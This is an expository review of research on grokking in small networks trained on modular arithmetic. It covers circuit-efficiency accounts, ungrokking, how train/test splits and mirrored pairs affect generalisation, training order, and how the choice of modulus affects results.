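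Tian and colleagues later drew a diagram for each of several dataset sizes. Their task was x^y modulo 1997, and they enlarged the dataset by increasing the number of operands from 97 to 1,997. As the dataset grew, memorisation became rarer and then vanished, while comprehension appeared and spread. Confusion also became common at the larger sizes. Grokking did not appear in any of these diagrams, but it did appear at the intermediate sizes when they simplified the task by changing the modulus to 997. Evidently, a network can go from memorisation to prompt generalisation as the dataset grows without grokking at any size in between.

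### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a different account, based on which solution training favours once the network has fitted its training set. A "circuit" here is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers. The argument has five steps.

1. Once the network has fitted the training set, it can lower its loss further by making the correct scores larger. That usually takes larger weights, which weight decay opposes, and training settles where the two pressures balance.
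2. Two kinds of circuit can fit the training set. A memorising circuit stores the answers, and a generalising circuit computes them. The more efficient circuit is the one that produces a given score with a smaller weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
3. The memorising circuit develops faster, so it is the first to fit the training set.
4. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, the network can keep its scores high at a lower cost by strengthening that circuit and weakening the other. Held-out accuracy rises as this happens.
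5. Each additional training pair is one more answer for the memorising circuit to store, so its efficiency falls as the dataset grows. The generalising circuit already gets the new pair right, and its efficiency stays the same.

The fifth step implies that the two circuits are equally efficient at some dataset size, which the DeepMind team calls the critical dataset size. Well above this size, training should eventually favour the generalising circuit. Well below it, memorising is more efficient, and more training should not help the model generalise.

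To check that these ingredients are enough, the team built a simulation with two fixed answer tables, one for each circuit, and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each table. The simulation reproduced the delay. When they made the generalising table less efficient than the memorising one, held-out loss stayed high throughout. When they let both strengthen at the same speed, the delay disappeared. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but not that real networks work this way, because the team set the efficiencies and speeds by hand.

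### The tests on trained networks

The team tested the account on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. They first measured efficiency in networks with only one kind of circuit. They trained on random labels to get networks that could only memorise, and on large datasets to get networks that generalised. In the generalising networks, they checked that the trigonometric algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of the scores. As the account predicts, memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same scores as the dataset grew, while generalising networks did not. The results varied a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the generalising ones, so the critical dataset size may differ between runs.

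In the most striking test, the team trained a network on the whole table until its accuracy was perfect, then continued training it on a smaller subset of the same pairs. Under this account, the network should go back to memorising if the subset is below the critical size. As predicted, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero when the subset was too small, and the change happened over a narrow range of subset sizes. The team calls this return to memorising "ungrokking" and saw the same pattern on several other tasks.

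Ungrokking is hard to explain if a small dataset only makes the rule harder to learn, since these networks had already learned it. Liu and colleagues' theory does not predict it either. Once the embeddings lie on the line, they satisfy every equation, and removing training pairs only removes equations, so nothing in the simplified loss would push the embeddings out of place. In the DeepMind account, weight decay provides that push, because memorising a few answers takes smaller weights than the general algorithm does.

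The account also predicts that the strength of weight decay should not move the boundary, as long as there is some. Stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits without changing which circuit has the smaller penalty. The curves for different strengths were almost identical. This is consistent with the large effect of weight decay in training from scratch, where stronger decay can make a model generalise within the step budget without altering the final balance between the circuits. The prediction does not apply to Tian and colleagues' runs at 40%, which had no weight decay.

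In the last test, the team looked for networks that end up between the two solutions. They trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six of the 200 runs ended with clearly partial generalisation, which the team calls "semi-grokking", and one finished at 83% held-out accuracy. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the account than ungrokking, because the account allows partial generalisation but doesn't require it. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully, and the team guesses that many of the partial cases would have done so too with more training.

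These sizes also help explain the first row of Nanda and colleagues' sweep, which used a similar network and the same table. The DeepMind estimate is somewhat below 1,500 pairs, or 12% of the table. The 20% runs had about 2,550 pairs, well above that estimate, so they probably failed because they weren't trained for long enough. The 10% runs, with about 1,280 pairs, are too close to the estimate to classify.

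### Objections and later evidence

The DeepMind team regards the dependence on weight decay as the biggest limitation of its account. Power and colleagues' division run used no weight decay and still generalised. The team suggests that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, though more slowly, but did not test this. The account also does not explain why the generalising circuit develops later, so it can explain why a network with enough data eventually generalises, but not why the delay nearly disappears when the network trains on 60% of the table. Nor does it predict the steep rise in the time needed to generalise near the threshold, which the team lists as an open puzzle. Liu and colleagues' theory accounts for this rise better, at least for its toy task.

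Later work partly supports this account. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained perceptrons on addition modulo 59 with training fractions from 30% to 65%. When held-out accuracy reached 90%, the total weight norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 across the whole range, as expected if the generalising circuit needs the same weight norm however much data there is. This support is indirect because the total may still include some memorising weights.

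Networks whose norm was held at a chosen value throughout training generalised at every value tested within 15% of the usual one, but took exponentially longer at higher norms. So a network does not have to reach a particular norm before it generalises. This is compatible with circuit efficiency, because a network with a fixed norm can still lower its loss by shifting more of that norm to the more efficient circuit.

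Truong and colleagues also review findings that the weight norm alone can't explain. In some experiments on images and text, networks generalised late without weight decay and while their weight norm was rising. In another, a sparse network generalised faster than a dense one with the same norm. The DeepMind team had already noted that networks face other constraints, such as limited room in their internal activations.

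Tian and colleagues object to the idea of a critical training-set size, which both Liu and colleagues and the DeepMind team have proposed. Their transformer normally generalises when trained on half of the table for modulus 97, but it failed to do so with the same number of training pairs when they kept each pair (a, b) on the same side of the split as (b, a).

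## How the choice of held-out pairs affects generalisation

When an addition table is split at random, many held-out pairs also appear in the training set with their operands swapped. Tian and colleagues' result depends on this overlap.

### Mirror images in a random split

An addition table lists 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 in separate cells. A transformer receives the two symbols in different positions, so at the start of training these are two unrelated inputs. A random split also assigns each of them to the training set or the held-out set independently. With half of the table in the training set, about a quarter of these mirrored pairs have both orders in training, a quarter have both held out, and half have one in each set.

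The probability that a held-out pair has its mirror image in the training set equals the training fraction, f, except for doubles such as 5 + 5, which are their own mirror images. A network that only memorises but ignores the order of the operands would therefore get about a fraction f of the held-out pairs right. This probably explains the 20% plateau in Manir and Rupa's example run.

Tian and colleagues propose a measure called symmetry-aware coverage, the share of unordered pairs {a, b} that appear in the training set in at least one order. For a random split, we can derive it in three steps.

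1. If a and b differ, the training set misses the pair only when both orders fall in the held-out set. The probability of that is (1 − f)², so the probability of covering the pair is 1 − (1 − f)², or 2f − f².
2. A double occupies only one cell, so the probability of covering it is f.
3. A table for modulus p has p doubles and p(p − 1)/2 other unordered pairs. Doubles therefore make up 2/(p + 1) of the total.

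Putting these together gives

coverage = 2/(p + 1) × f + (p − 1)/(p + 1) × (2f − f²)

For modulus 97 there are 4,753 unordered pairs, and the formula gives 0.635 for a training fraction of 40% and 0.745 for 50%. Tian and colleagues list 0.637 and 0.747 because their formula weights doubles by their share of the cells, 1/p, instead of their share of the unordered pairs. The difference is too small to matter here.

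### Keeping mirror images together

In their main experiment, Tian and colleagues put both orders of every pair on the same side of the split, with 4,705 pairs in one part and 4,704 in the other. They trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 for 150,000 full-batch steps. These settings produced grokking with an ordinary random split of the same size, but when both orders were kept together, held-out accuracy stayed low and held-out loss did not fall. They repeated this with ten seeds and different splits, and held-out accuracy stayed low in every run.

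The two training sets are the same size, but the random one is more informative. If we count 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one sum, the random set contains about 3,540 distinct sums and the mirrored set only about 2,380. By this measure, the mirrored split is equivalent to a random split that uses 29% of the table for training.

To find out where grokking returns, Tian and colleagues kept half of the table in training and lowered the share of mirrored pairs that stayed on the same side. They compared this series with random splits of different sizes:

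| Training set | Mirrored pairs on the same side | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the table | 100% | 0.500 | No grokking |
| Half of the table | 70% | 0.648 | No complete grokking |
| Half of the table | 60% | 0.680 | Grokking |
| Random 40% | About 52% | 0.637 | No complete grokking |
| Random 45% | About 50% | 0.695 | Grokking |

The change occurs at almost the same coverage in both series. The coverage of 0.680 given for a 60% share looks wrong, but correcting it makes the match closer. With half of the table in training and a share s of mirrored pairs kept together, coverage should be close to 1 − s/2, which is about 0.70 for a share of 60%. The other values in that series fit this rule.

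The same experiments are evidence against the simpler explanation that the networks need mirror images to copy from. In both the random split at 40%, which failed, and the run with 60% of mirrored pairs kept together, which succeeded, 40% of the held-out pairs had a mirror image in the training set. Coverage does distinguish the two runs. However, each series locates the threshold only to within one step of the sweep, so the agreement is approximate.

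Random splits would not produce the failure by chance. At a training fraction of 50%, the share of mirrored pairs on the same side of the split is typically within one percentage point of 50%, so an experimenter who used only random splits would never see a share of 70%.

A geometric account of grokking led Tian and colleagues to the experiment. They define a dataset's low-loss region as all the weight settings for which the loss on that dataset is below a threshold. The training set and the held-out set each have such a region. Training first moves the weights into the training set's region. The weights keep moving because the training loss can still fall, and they may later enter the overlap between the two regions. In the random-split run, the training loss fell from about 0.002 to about 0.0002 between when the network fitted the training set and when it generalised. On this account, grokking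 requires that the regions differ enough for a network to enter one without the other, and that the training set contain enough information for the network to learn the task.

Two supposed signs of grokking also appeared in the failed runs, so neither is enough to show that a network will generalise. The training loss still had sudden spikes, which earlier researchers had linked to grokking. Some Fourier frequencies also stood out in the weights, though much less clearly than in a network that had generalised.

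The geometric account gives no figure for how much information is enough. Tian and colleagues treat information and task complexity qualitatively, and the coverage threshold comes only from the experiments.

### Other networks generalise at lower coverage

All runs in that comparison had zero weight decay. Several experiments with weight decay, including two that remove mirror images altogether, test how general the threshold is.

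*Two Speeds of Learning* keeps only pairs in which a is larger than b. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, Salah and Yevick (2024) also keep only one order of each pair, for modulus 53. Their network is a two-layer perceptron with no embeddings, and it receives each operand as a row of zeros with a single 1.

| Experiment | Modulus | Network | Weight decay | Distinct sums in training (approx.) | Coverage | Result |
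|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror images together, Tian and colleagues | 97 | Transformer | None | 2,380 | 0.50 | No generalisation |
| Random 20%, Manir and Rupa | 97 | Transformer | 1 | 1,700 | 0.36 | Grokking |
| Random 30%, Nanda and colleagues | 113 | Transformer | 1 | 3,260 | 0.51 | Grokking |
| One order only, 60%, *Two Speeds of Learning* | 113 | Transformer | 1 | 3,800 | 0.60 | Grokking |
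| One order only, 50%, *Two Speeds of Learning* | 113 | Perceptron | 1 | 3,160 | 0.50 | Grokking |
| One order only, 50%, Salah and Yevick | 53 | Perceptron | Some | 700 | 0.50 | At most 85% accuracy |
| One order only, 80%, Salah and Yevick | 53 | Perceptron | Some | 1,100 | 0.80 | Generalisation |

Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked at about the same coverage as the mirrored split that failed. This seems to count against a fixed threshold, but their modulus was larger, so the same coverage included more distinct sums. Their training set contained about 3,260, close to the number at which Tian and colleagues' transformers began to grok. The two results agree if grokking depends on the number of distinct sums rather than the share.

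Manir and Rupa's runs avoid this problem because they used the same table as Tian and colleagues. Their training set had a coverage of only 0.36, and all five transformers still generalised. A coverage of 0.50 is therefore enough at modulus 97 under some training settings. Weight decay is again the most likely reason for the different results, though the networks also differed in other ways. I expect the mirrored split would also produce grokking with a weight decay of 1. Rerunning Tian and colleagues' experiment with only that setting changed would test this directly.

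The transformer in *Two Speeds of Learning* grokked without mirror images in its training set, so grokking does not depend on them. This result is less useful for locating a threshold, because the network had more distinct sums than Nanda and colleagues' did and always received the larger number first, so it never had to learn that order doesn't matter. The perceptron in the same paper adds the two embeddings, so removing one order from its training set only removes duplicates.

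Salah and Yevick's results fit the idea of coverage well at a single modulus. For modulus 53, an ordinary random split that trains on half of the table has a coverage of about 0.74, and their network grokked on such a split. When the data included only one order of each pair, training on half of it gave a coverage of 0.50, and accuracy peaked at 85%. A different activation function and a third layer gave similar results. Raising the training fraction to 80% brought coverage above 0.74, and the network generalised.

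The next experiment returned to a training fraction of 50% and raised the modulus to 75, which made the one-order dataset about as large as the full table for modulus 53. Accuracy rose substantially but did not reach 100%. Coverage was the same as before, so the share of the table cannot be the only factor that affects accuracy. Coverage is therefore a poor way to compare tables of different sizes, though it works well for comparing splits of the same table.

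### When networks learn that order does not matter

Coverage counts 5 + 3 as redundant once 3 + 5 is in the training set. This describes what a network gains from its data only if the network at some point uses the fact that a + b = b + a. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, tested when this happens by measuring how often a network gave the same answer to a + b and b + a. They followed the set-up of Nanda and colleagues, with modulus 113 and 30% of the table in training.

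Tan and Huang found that the network did not learn to ignore the order of the operands, even on its training pairs, until it grokked. This symmetry is simpler than the full rule, and Power and colleagues had suggested that transformers can learn it easily, but evidently this one did not while it was only memorising.

A transformer's held-out accuracy can stay low during the delay even though 30% of the held-out pairs have a mirror image in training, because the transformer learns the answer for (a, b) without yet giving the same answer for (b, a). Perceptrons that add their embeddings give both orders the same answer from the first training step.

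Tan and Huang next tried to make the network generalise earlier. They first added random noise to the token embeddings during training. The network then learned the symmetry soon after fitting the training set, and it generalised earlier. In another version, they penalised any difference between the scores for a + b and b + a, which sped up generalisation even more. They concluded that the noise works because it helps the network learn the commutative law.

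The second experiment is weaker support for this than it seems. The penalty applies to the mirror image of every training pair, and most of these mirror images are held out. Pushing their scores towards those of the training pairs comes close to giving the network the held-out labels. In effect, the penalty raises the training fraction from 30% to about 51%, and Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked sooner with more data even without the penalty. The noise experiment does not have this problem, but it shows only that the network learned both the symmetry and the full rule earlier, not that one caused the other.

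### Splits that favour some numbers

A split can also be uneven in how often each residue appears. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of choosing the training set for a perceptron with embeddings at modulus 97. They set aside a random 20% of the table for testing, then drew 30% of the table from the remainder for training, at random, uniformly (spreading the combinations of a and b evenly), or with a skew towards some values of a.

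With the skewed training set, the network fitted its training pairs but consistently generalised less well. Uniform training sets generally led to faster generalisation than random ones when batches were small, but the two did almost equally well with batches of 512 pairs.

AlquBoj and colleagues explain this by how often each embedding receives an update. For simple gradient descent with weight decay, the expected change in the embedding e of a residue is

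expected change in e = −ηλe − ηp × gradient

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and p here stands for the probability that the residue appears in a batch. The gradient acts only when the residue appears, but weight decay acts at every step. An embedding that rarely appears therefore shrinks most of the time and learns slowly.

Batch size affects how often each residue contributes to an update. A batch of 64 pairs contains 128 operands, so by a rough calculation any given residue is missing from about 27% of batches. With 512 pairs, it is missing from about one batch in 40,000. In full-batch training, every residue in the training set contributes to every update.

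The explanation is less convincing for the gap between uniform and random splits. In a random training set of this size, each residue appears about 58 times, give or take 6, so evening out the counts should not change the update frequencies much. For the skewed split, another possible cause is that a residue with few training pairs has few equations to determine its embedding, and would be hard to learn even if the network saw those pairs at every step. Full-batch training on a skewed split would help to separate the two explanations.

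### The order of the training examples

Experimenters who train in batches normally reshuffle the training set before every epoch. LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that reshuffling discards useful information, and that a fixed order lets a network generalise from less data.

The main experiment used addition modulo 9,973, with 300,000 training pairs (0.3% of the table) and a million test pairs. A two-layer transformer trained on the same pairs in four different orders, in batches of 256:

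| Order of the training pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed, sorted by the remainder of a on division by 99, then by a | 99.5% test accuracy at epoch 487 |
| Fixed, a single random shuffle | 99.5% test accuracy at epoch 659 |
| Reshuffled every epoch | 0.30% test accuracy after 5,000 epochs |
| Fixed, sorted by the answer | Chance accuracy after 5,000 epochs |

In LeDoux's explanation, the gradient for one batch depends on which batch came before it, because each update moves the weights. These effects point in different directions and mostly cancel if the order changes every epoch, but they recur and can add up if the order is fixed. Sorting by the answer also fixes the order, but each batch then contains only eight or nine different answers and the next batch contains different ones, so the updates work against each other. The network trained this way did not even fit its training set.

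There is good evidence that the order affects what the network learns. Under the first order, the strongest Fourier frequency in the embeddings was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. LeDoux found the same frequency with all six seeds, even though each seed also selected different training pairs. The sorting interval of 99 exists only in the sequence, not in any single training pair, so the network must have learned the frequency from the order.

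The claim about data is less secure. LeDoux ran the reshuffled baseline with only one seed, but ran each fixed order with six. All six runs with a fixed random shuffle generalised within 700 epochs, as did five of the six sorted runs. LeDoux also describes the reshuffled network as beginning a slow approach to grokking in its last epochs, so it may have had enough data but too little time. In that case, the fixed orders made learning faster without lowering the critical dataset size. Testing this would require varying the size of the training set under each order and training for longer.

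The training set is also less sparse than the figure of 0.3% suggests, because each residue appears in about 60 training pairs, roughly as often as in a 30% split for modulus 97. In a smaller trial at modulus 97, with 26.5% of the table, the reshuffled network generalised too, and the networks trained in fixed orders were only about 20% faster. This trial also used a single seed.

Grokking does not require a fixed order of training examples. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so their examples had no order.

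### Grokking as a shift between training and test data

In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) propose a more general account in which the split is the main cause of the delay. They argue that grokking comes from a distribution shift, a difference between the statistical properties of the training and test data. On this view, small training sets are associated with grokking because small samples are likely to be unrepresentative.

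The idea was tested on artificial clusters of points. The first dataset has four classes of two clusters each, with all eight clusters equally far apart. Thinning out some of the clusters in the training set creates a shift. For example, a training set of about 2,000 points might contain 416 points from each full cluster but only 84 from each thinned one.

Removing a cluster completely from the training set left test accuracy stuck at a plateau. When a small share of its points was put back, the network generalised, but late. This delay occurred even with training sets of 4,000 or 5,000 points, where balanced sampling produced little grokking. In the second dataset, each class has ten clusters that lie closer to one another than to the clusters of other classes. The networks trained on it generalised late even when some clusters were missing from training, presumably because neighbouring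 clusters carried enough information about them.

These experiments show that an uneven training set can delay generalisation, at least under their training settings. They do not isolate the shift as the cause, because Carvalho and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by 8 in all the reported runs, and large initial weights are a known way of inducing grokking. Small balanced training sets also produced grokking, without any deliberate shift. Accidental imbalances could explain this, but then almost any finite training set would count as shifted.

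That difficulty is worse for modular tables. A random split draws the training and held-out pairs by the same procedure, so residues and answers occur at about the same rates in both sets, and networks still grok. In another sense the distribution shift is total, because no held-out pair appears in training, but this is true of every split, including those where networks generalise immediately and those where they never do.

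If accidental imbalances in a random split caused the delay, a uniform split should shorten it at any batch size, but in AlquBoj and colleagues' comparison it made almost no difference with batches of 512. Tian and colleagues' mirrored split is also hard to describe as a shift in this sense, because it leaves the expected frequency of every residue unchanged. It changes how many of the held-out answers follow from the training pairs by symmetry.

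The cluster experiments closely resemble modular arithmetic with a skewed split. If an experimenter holds out every pair that contains 5, the embedding of 5 never receives a useful gradient, and the network has no basis for answering questions about it. Including a few pairs with 5 in training makes learning possible. The account is therefore plausible for splits that underrepresent particular residues, but it does not explain results from the standard random split.

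### Using one held-out set to tune and to report

Machine-learning researchers commonly divide their data into three parts. They train on one, use a second (the validation set) to choose settings such as the learning rate, and use the third (the test set) only for the final result. Many experiments on modular tables divide the data into just two parts, so researchers use the same held-out pairs to choose settings and to measure the result they report.

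Choosing settings by held-out accuracy cannot make a network that has only memorised look as if it has learned addition. Suppose an experimenter trains a network from scratch under each of 97 combinations of settings and keeps the one with the best held-out accuracy. That choice conveys at most as much information as one answer in the addition table for modulus 97, since both have 97 possibilities. With a training fraction of 20%, there are more than 7,500 held-out answers, so 99% accuracy on them is real generalisation, however many settings the experimenter tried.

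Using the held-out pairs to choose a network's settings is a problem for claims about how little data the network needs, how long it takes to generalise, or which method is faster. If only one of many settings generalises from 20% of the table, the result shows that 20% can be enough, but the experimenter used the other 80% to find that setting. Someone with only the training pairs would not know which setting to choose or how long to train.

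A comparison between two methods is less reliable when one has been tuned more than the other. AlquBoj and colleagues propose training the embeddings with a higher learning rate than the rest of the network. They chose a ratio of 10 partly from the sizes of the weight matrices, and supported the choice with a sweep of test accuracy on four tasks. They then compared the method with ordinary Adam, using the same base learning rate for both. Because they had checked the new method's extra setting, the ratio, against test accuracy, part of its advantage may come from tuning. The shifts in Manir and Rupa's comparison of transformers and perceptrons show how large the effects of tuning can be.

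LeDoux ended each run when test accuracy first reached 99.5%. With a million test pairs, sampling error is negligible, but the network's accuracy fluctuated, falling as low as 92.7% during the last 100 epochs of the sorted run. The recorded accuracy is therefore a high point. This hardly matters in a comparison with 0.30% accuracy, but it makes the difference between 487 and 659 epochs less meaningful.

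A modular arithmetic table is large enough for a separate validation set. AlquBoj and colleagues' procedure leaves half of the table in neither the training set nor the test set, and they could have used that half to choose the learning-rate ratio. For addition, though, a random split would put many pairs (a, b) in the validation set and their reversals (b, a) in the test set. Once a network gives the same answer in both orders, its validation and test scores partly measure the same thing. Experimenters can avoid this by keeping both orders of a pair in the same set, or by tuning on one modulus and reporting results for another.

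## How the modulus and the choice of addition or multiplication affect results

Experimenters who compare moduli usually keep the training fraction fixed, so a larger modulus also brings more training data. With modulus p, a training fraction f gives f × p² pairs, or f × p pairs for each answer. At 30%, modulus 53 gives 843 training pairs and modulus 113 gives 3,831. A model trained on modulus 113 therefore has about twice as many answers to learn, but more than four times as many pairs to learn them from.

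An experimenter could instead match the number of pairs per answer, or the total number of pairs:

| Modulus | Training fraction | Training pairs | Pairs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 843 | 16 |
| 113 | 30% | 3,831 | 34 |
| 113 | 14% | 1,788 | 16 |
| 113 | 6.6% | 843 | 7 |

The choice can determine whether the larger modulus looks easier or harder. Nanda and colleagues' transformers for modulus 113 grokked when trained on 30% of the table, but did not generalise within 40,000 steps when trained on 10% or 20%. A network trained with the settings in either of the last two rows would probably also fail to generalise within 40,000 steps.

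### Delays at seven primes

The most detailed sweep over moduli is in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* by Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), a separate paper from *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained a one-layer transformer of width 128 on half of the addition table for each of seven primes, with seven seeds per prime, a weight decay of 1 and batches of 512 pairs.

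| Modulus | Training pairs | Steps to memorise | Steps to generalise | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1,404 | 250 | 2,336 | 2,086 |
| 67 | 2,244 | 364 | 2,079 | 1,715 |
| 89 | 3,960 | 629 | 1,957 | 1,328 |
| 97 | 4,704 | 736 | 1,686 | 950 |
| 101 | 5,100 | 779 | 1,721 | 942 |
| 113 | 6,384 | 936 | 1,607 | 671 |
| 127 | 8,064 | 1,086 | 1,671 | 585 |

Between the smallest and the largest modulus, the mean delay from memorisation to generalisation fell by 72%, but the time to generalise fell by only 28%. More than half of the drop in the delay came from slower memorisation, which made the delay start later.

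Memorisation was probably slower at larger moduli because the batch size was fixed. One pass through the training set takes about three steps at modulus 53 and sixteen at modulus 127. Memorisation took roughly 70 to 90 passes at every modulus, but the delay before generalisation shrank from about 750 passes to fewer than 40 as the modulus increased. The network therefore saw each pair fewer times before generalising on the larger tables, though the size of this effect depends heavily on whether training is measured in steps or passes.

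Truong and colleagues explain the trend by the size of the weights. They argue that weight decay has to shrink the network from a large memorising state to a smaller generalising one, and that the delay depends on the ratio between the two sizes. This ratio fell as the modulus rose from 53 to 127, because the squared weight norm at memorisation fell from 5,366 to 3,207 while the norm after generalisation rose from 188 to 428. They attribute the change to the network's fixed width of 128, which the largest modulus almost equals.

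This explains the direction of the trend but not its full size. Their formula predicts that the delay falls by 40%, from 1,679 to 1,004 steps. The smaller norms may also come from later memorisation rather than from the width, because a network that memorises later has spent longer under weight decay when its norm is measured. One of their runs at modulus 97 memorised at step 1,200 instead of the usual 800, and its squared norm was 2,256 instead of about 3,900. Varying the width at a single modulus would separate the two explanations.

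The sweep also did not control for the amount of data. The largest modulus had nearly six times as many training pairs as the smallest, and more data shortens the delay even when the modulus stays the same. These results therefore do not show that a larger modulus itself makes the task easier.

A second comparison of primes has a similar problem. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, tested a transformer modified to grok quickly. They fixed the length of its internal vectors at one, normalised the weights of the output layer, multiplied the scores by ten and removed weight decay. They started the embeddings as sines and cosines at a few chosen frequencies. Trained on 30% of the table, this network learned addition within 50,000 epochs in all ten runs at modulus 97 and in none at modulus 59.

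Modulus 59 provided only 1,044 training pairs, compared with 2,823 for modulus 97. But Hampton and colleagues also used the same starting frequencies for every prime, and a set chosen for a larger prime may suit 59 badly. Modulus 59 has only 29 different frequencies, because k and 59 − k produce the same cosine. Hampton and colleagues suggest varying both the frequencies and their number at this modulus. The modulus alone is unlikely to explain the failure, since the perceptrons in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* learned the same table from 30% of its pairs.

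### When the amount of data stays the same

With the same number of training pairs, a larger modulus appears to be harder. Truong and colleagues' transformers generalised at modulus 53 after about 2,300 steps of training on 1,404 pairs. At modulus 113, 1,404 pairs are 11% of the table. Nanda and colleagues' networks failed to generalise within 40,000 steps at two fractions, one below 11% and one above it. Both groups used one-layer transformers of width 128 with the same learning rate and weight decay, but their batch sizes differed, so the comparison is not exact.

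Ootani tested the effect of the modulus directly, using much smaller moduli and a tiny transformer, and also found that larger moduli required more training data. The inputs were always the digits 0 to 9, so a × b + c × d had 10,000 possible inputs whatever the modulus. Modulo 7, none of three runs succeeded with 5% of the inputs in training, and all three did with 10%. Modulo 9, two of three succeeded with 10% and all three with 20%. Modulo 10, success became reliable only between 20% and 40%.

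A simpler task, a × b + c, which has 1,000 possible inputs, gave a similar ordering. With 60% of the inputs in the training set, all ten seeds succeeded for every modulus from 5 to 8. Five of the ten succeeded for modulus 9, and three for modulus 10.

These results are compatible with the shorter delays at large primes. In the seven-prime sweep, raising the modulus increased the number of training pairs faster than the number of possible answers, whereas in Ootani's experiments it increased the number of possible answers without adding data.

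Ootani concludes that the number of possible answers, set by the modulus, is the main influence on results, and that the form of the calculation matters less. When networks trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 inputs, raising the modulus from 8 to 10 cut the number of successful seeds from ten to four for a × b + c × d, and from ten to three for (a + b) × (c + d). Swapping one calculation for the other at the same modulus changed the count by at most one. With 3,000 inputs, the difference between the moduli almost disappeared, so the network can represent the calculations at the larger modulus but needs more data to learn them.

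A lower modulus makes the data more redundant as well as reducing the number of possible answers. Modulo 8, the digits 8 and 9 stand for the same residues as 0 and 1, so some held-out inputs differ from a training input only in which digit represents a residue. By a short calculation, about 38% of held-out inputs have such an equivalent when the training set contains 2,000 inputs. Modulo 10, every digit is a different residue, so there are no such equivalents.

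Redundancy cannot fully explain the results either. With 30% of the inputs for a × b + c, none of ten seeds succeeded modulo 5, while all ten succeeded modulo 6, even though modulo 5 should be especially easy because each digit has the same remainder as exactly one other digit. Ootani attributes this to extra structure that arises when the modulus divides ten, but does not show how that structure would prevent learning. The relation between modulus and data is regular only when the training set is fairly large.

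Tian and colleagues reversed Ootani's design in their phase diagrams for x^y, increasing the number of operands while keeping the modulus at 1997. The outcome changed with the number of operands, and changed again when they lowered the modulus to 997. Both therefore matter, but an ordinary sweep over addition tables changes them together.

At large moduli, the share of the table a network needs can be very small. LeDoux's 0.3% of the table at modulus 9,973 still held about 30 pairs for each answer, close to the 34 in the standard 30% split at modulus 113. The number of pairs per answer may therefore be a better guide than the fraction when comparing tables of different sizes. It is only a rough guide, since LeDoux's reshuffled network did not generalise from the same pairs in the time allowed.

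### Prime and composite moduli

Almost all the moduli in these experiments are prime, although addition does not require this. The residues modulo 96 wrap round a circle just as those modulo 97 do, and adding still corresponds to rotation.

The modulus affects which frequencies are useful on their own. Suppose a network represents the residue a by the angle 2πka/N, where N is the modulus and k is the frequency. If k and N have a common factor greater than 1, several residues share the same angle. With N = 21 and k = 7, for example, the residues 0, 3 and 6 coincide, and the angle determines only the remainder after division by 3. All 48 possible frequencies give every residue its own angle at modulus 97, but only 16 of 48 do at modulus 96. The other 32 are still useful in combination, but a prime modulus makes all frequencies interchangeable, which simplifies the analysis.

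A composite modulus also allows a different way to solve the task. The Chinese remainder theorem implies that addition modulo 21 splits into separate additions modulo 3 and modulo 7. For example, 16 + 18 is 34, which is 13 modulo 21. Modulo 3, the operands are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Modulo 7, they are 2 and 4, which add up to 6. 13 is the only number from 0 to 20 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 6 when divided by 7.

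The choice of modulus matters more for multiplication, because a composite modulus has zero divisors, which are nonzero residues whose product is zero. Modulo 21, for example, 3 × 7 is 0. Division by 3 is impossible in general, because 3 × 1 and 3 × 8 both equal 3, so 3 ÷ 3 would have more than one answer. Some answers also appear more often than others. In the multiplication table modulo 10, zero fills 27 of the 100 cells, while 1 fills four. For many composite moduli, including 21, no primitive root exists, so a single renaming cannot turn multiplication into addition.

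With a prime modulus, the same residues work for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, except that zero cannot be a divisor. This is probably why primes became standard. Later researchers had a further reason to use primes after Power and colleagues used 97 and Nanda and colleagues used 113.

In *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026) trained networks on addition modulo ten composite numbers from 15 to 385, each a product of two or three different primes. They encoded each integer as fixed sines and cosines rather than learned embeddings, with separate groups for the primes from 3 to 23, and passed each group through a small feed-forward network before combining them.

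When the operands ranged up to 500 or more, every network reached perfect test accuracy. The researchers then set the features for one prime at a time to zero. Removing a prime that divides the modulus lowered accuracy by 29 to 88 percentage points. Removing any other prime had no detectable effect in 77% of the configurations. The networks evidently used the factors of the modulus as the Chinese remainder theorem suggests.

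The results from Hwang and colleagues are better evidence about how a network can use prime features than about generalisation from part of a table. The operands were often much larger than the modulus, and the training set contained 64,000 pairs. Modulo 15 there are only 225 combinations of residues, so practically every test pair had the same residues as many training pairs. Modulus 385, which has 148,225 combinations, was the only one with clearly fewer training pairs than combinations. Hwang and colleagues also used a single seed and no attention, and they excluded moduli with repeated prime factors, such as 96.

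These results don't show whether composite moduli are harder for an ordinary transformer with learned embeddings. Ootani used such a transformer and included the composite moduli 6, 8, 9 and 10, but redundancy and the number of answers also changed, which obscures any effect of the modulus being composite. The transformer did as well with modulus 8 as with the prime 7 on a × b + c, which suggests that a composite modulus is not a serious handicap.

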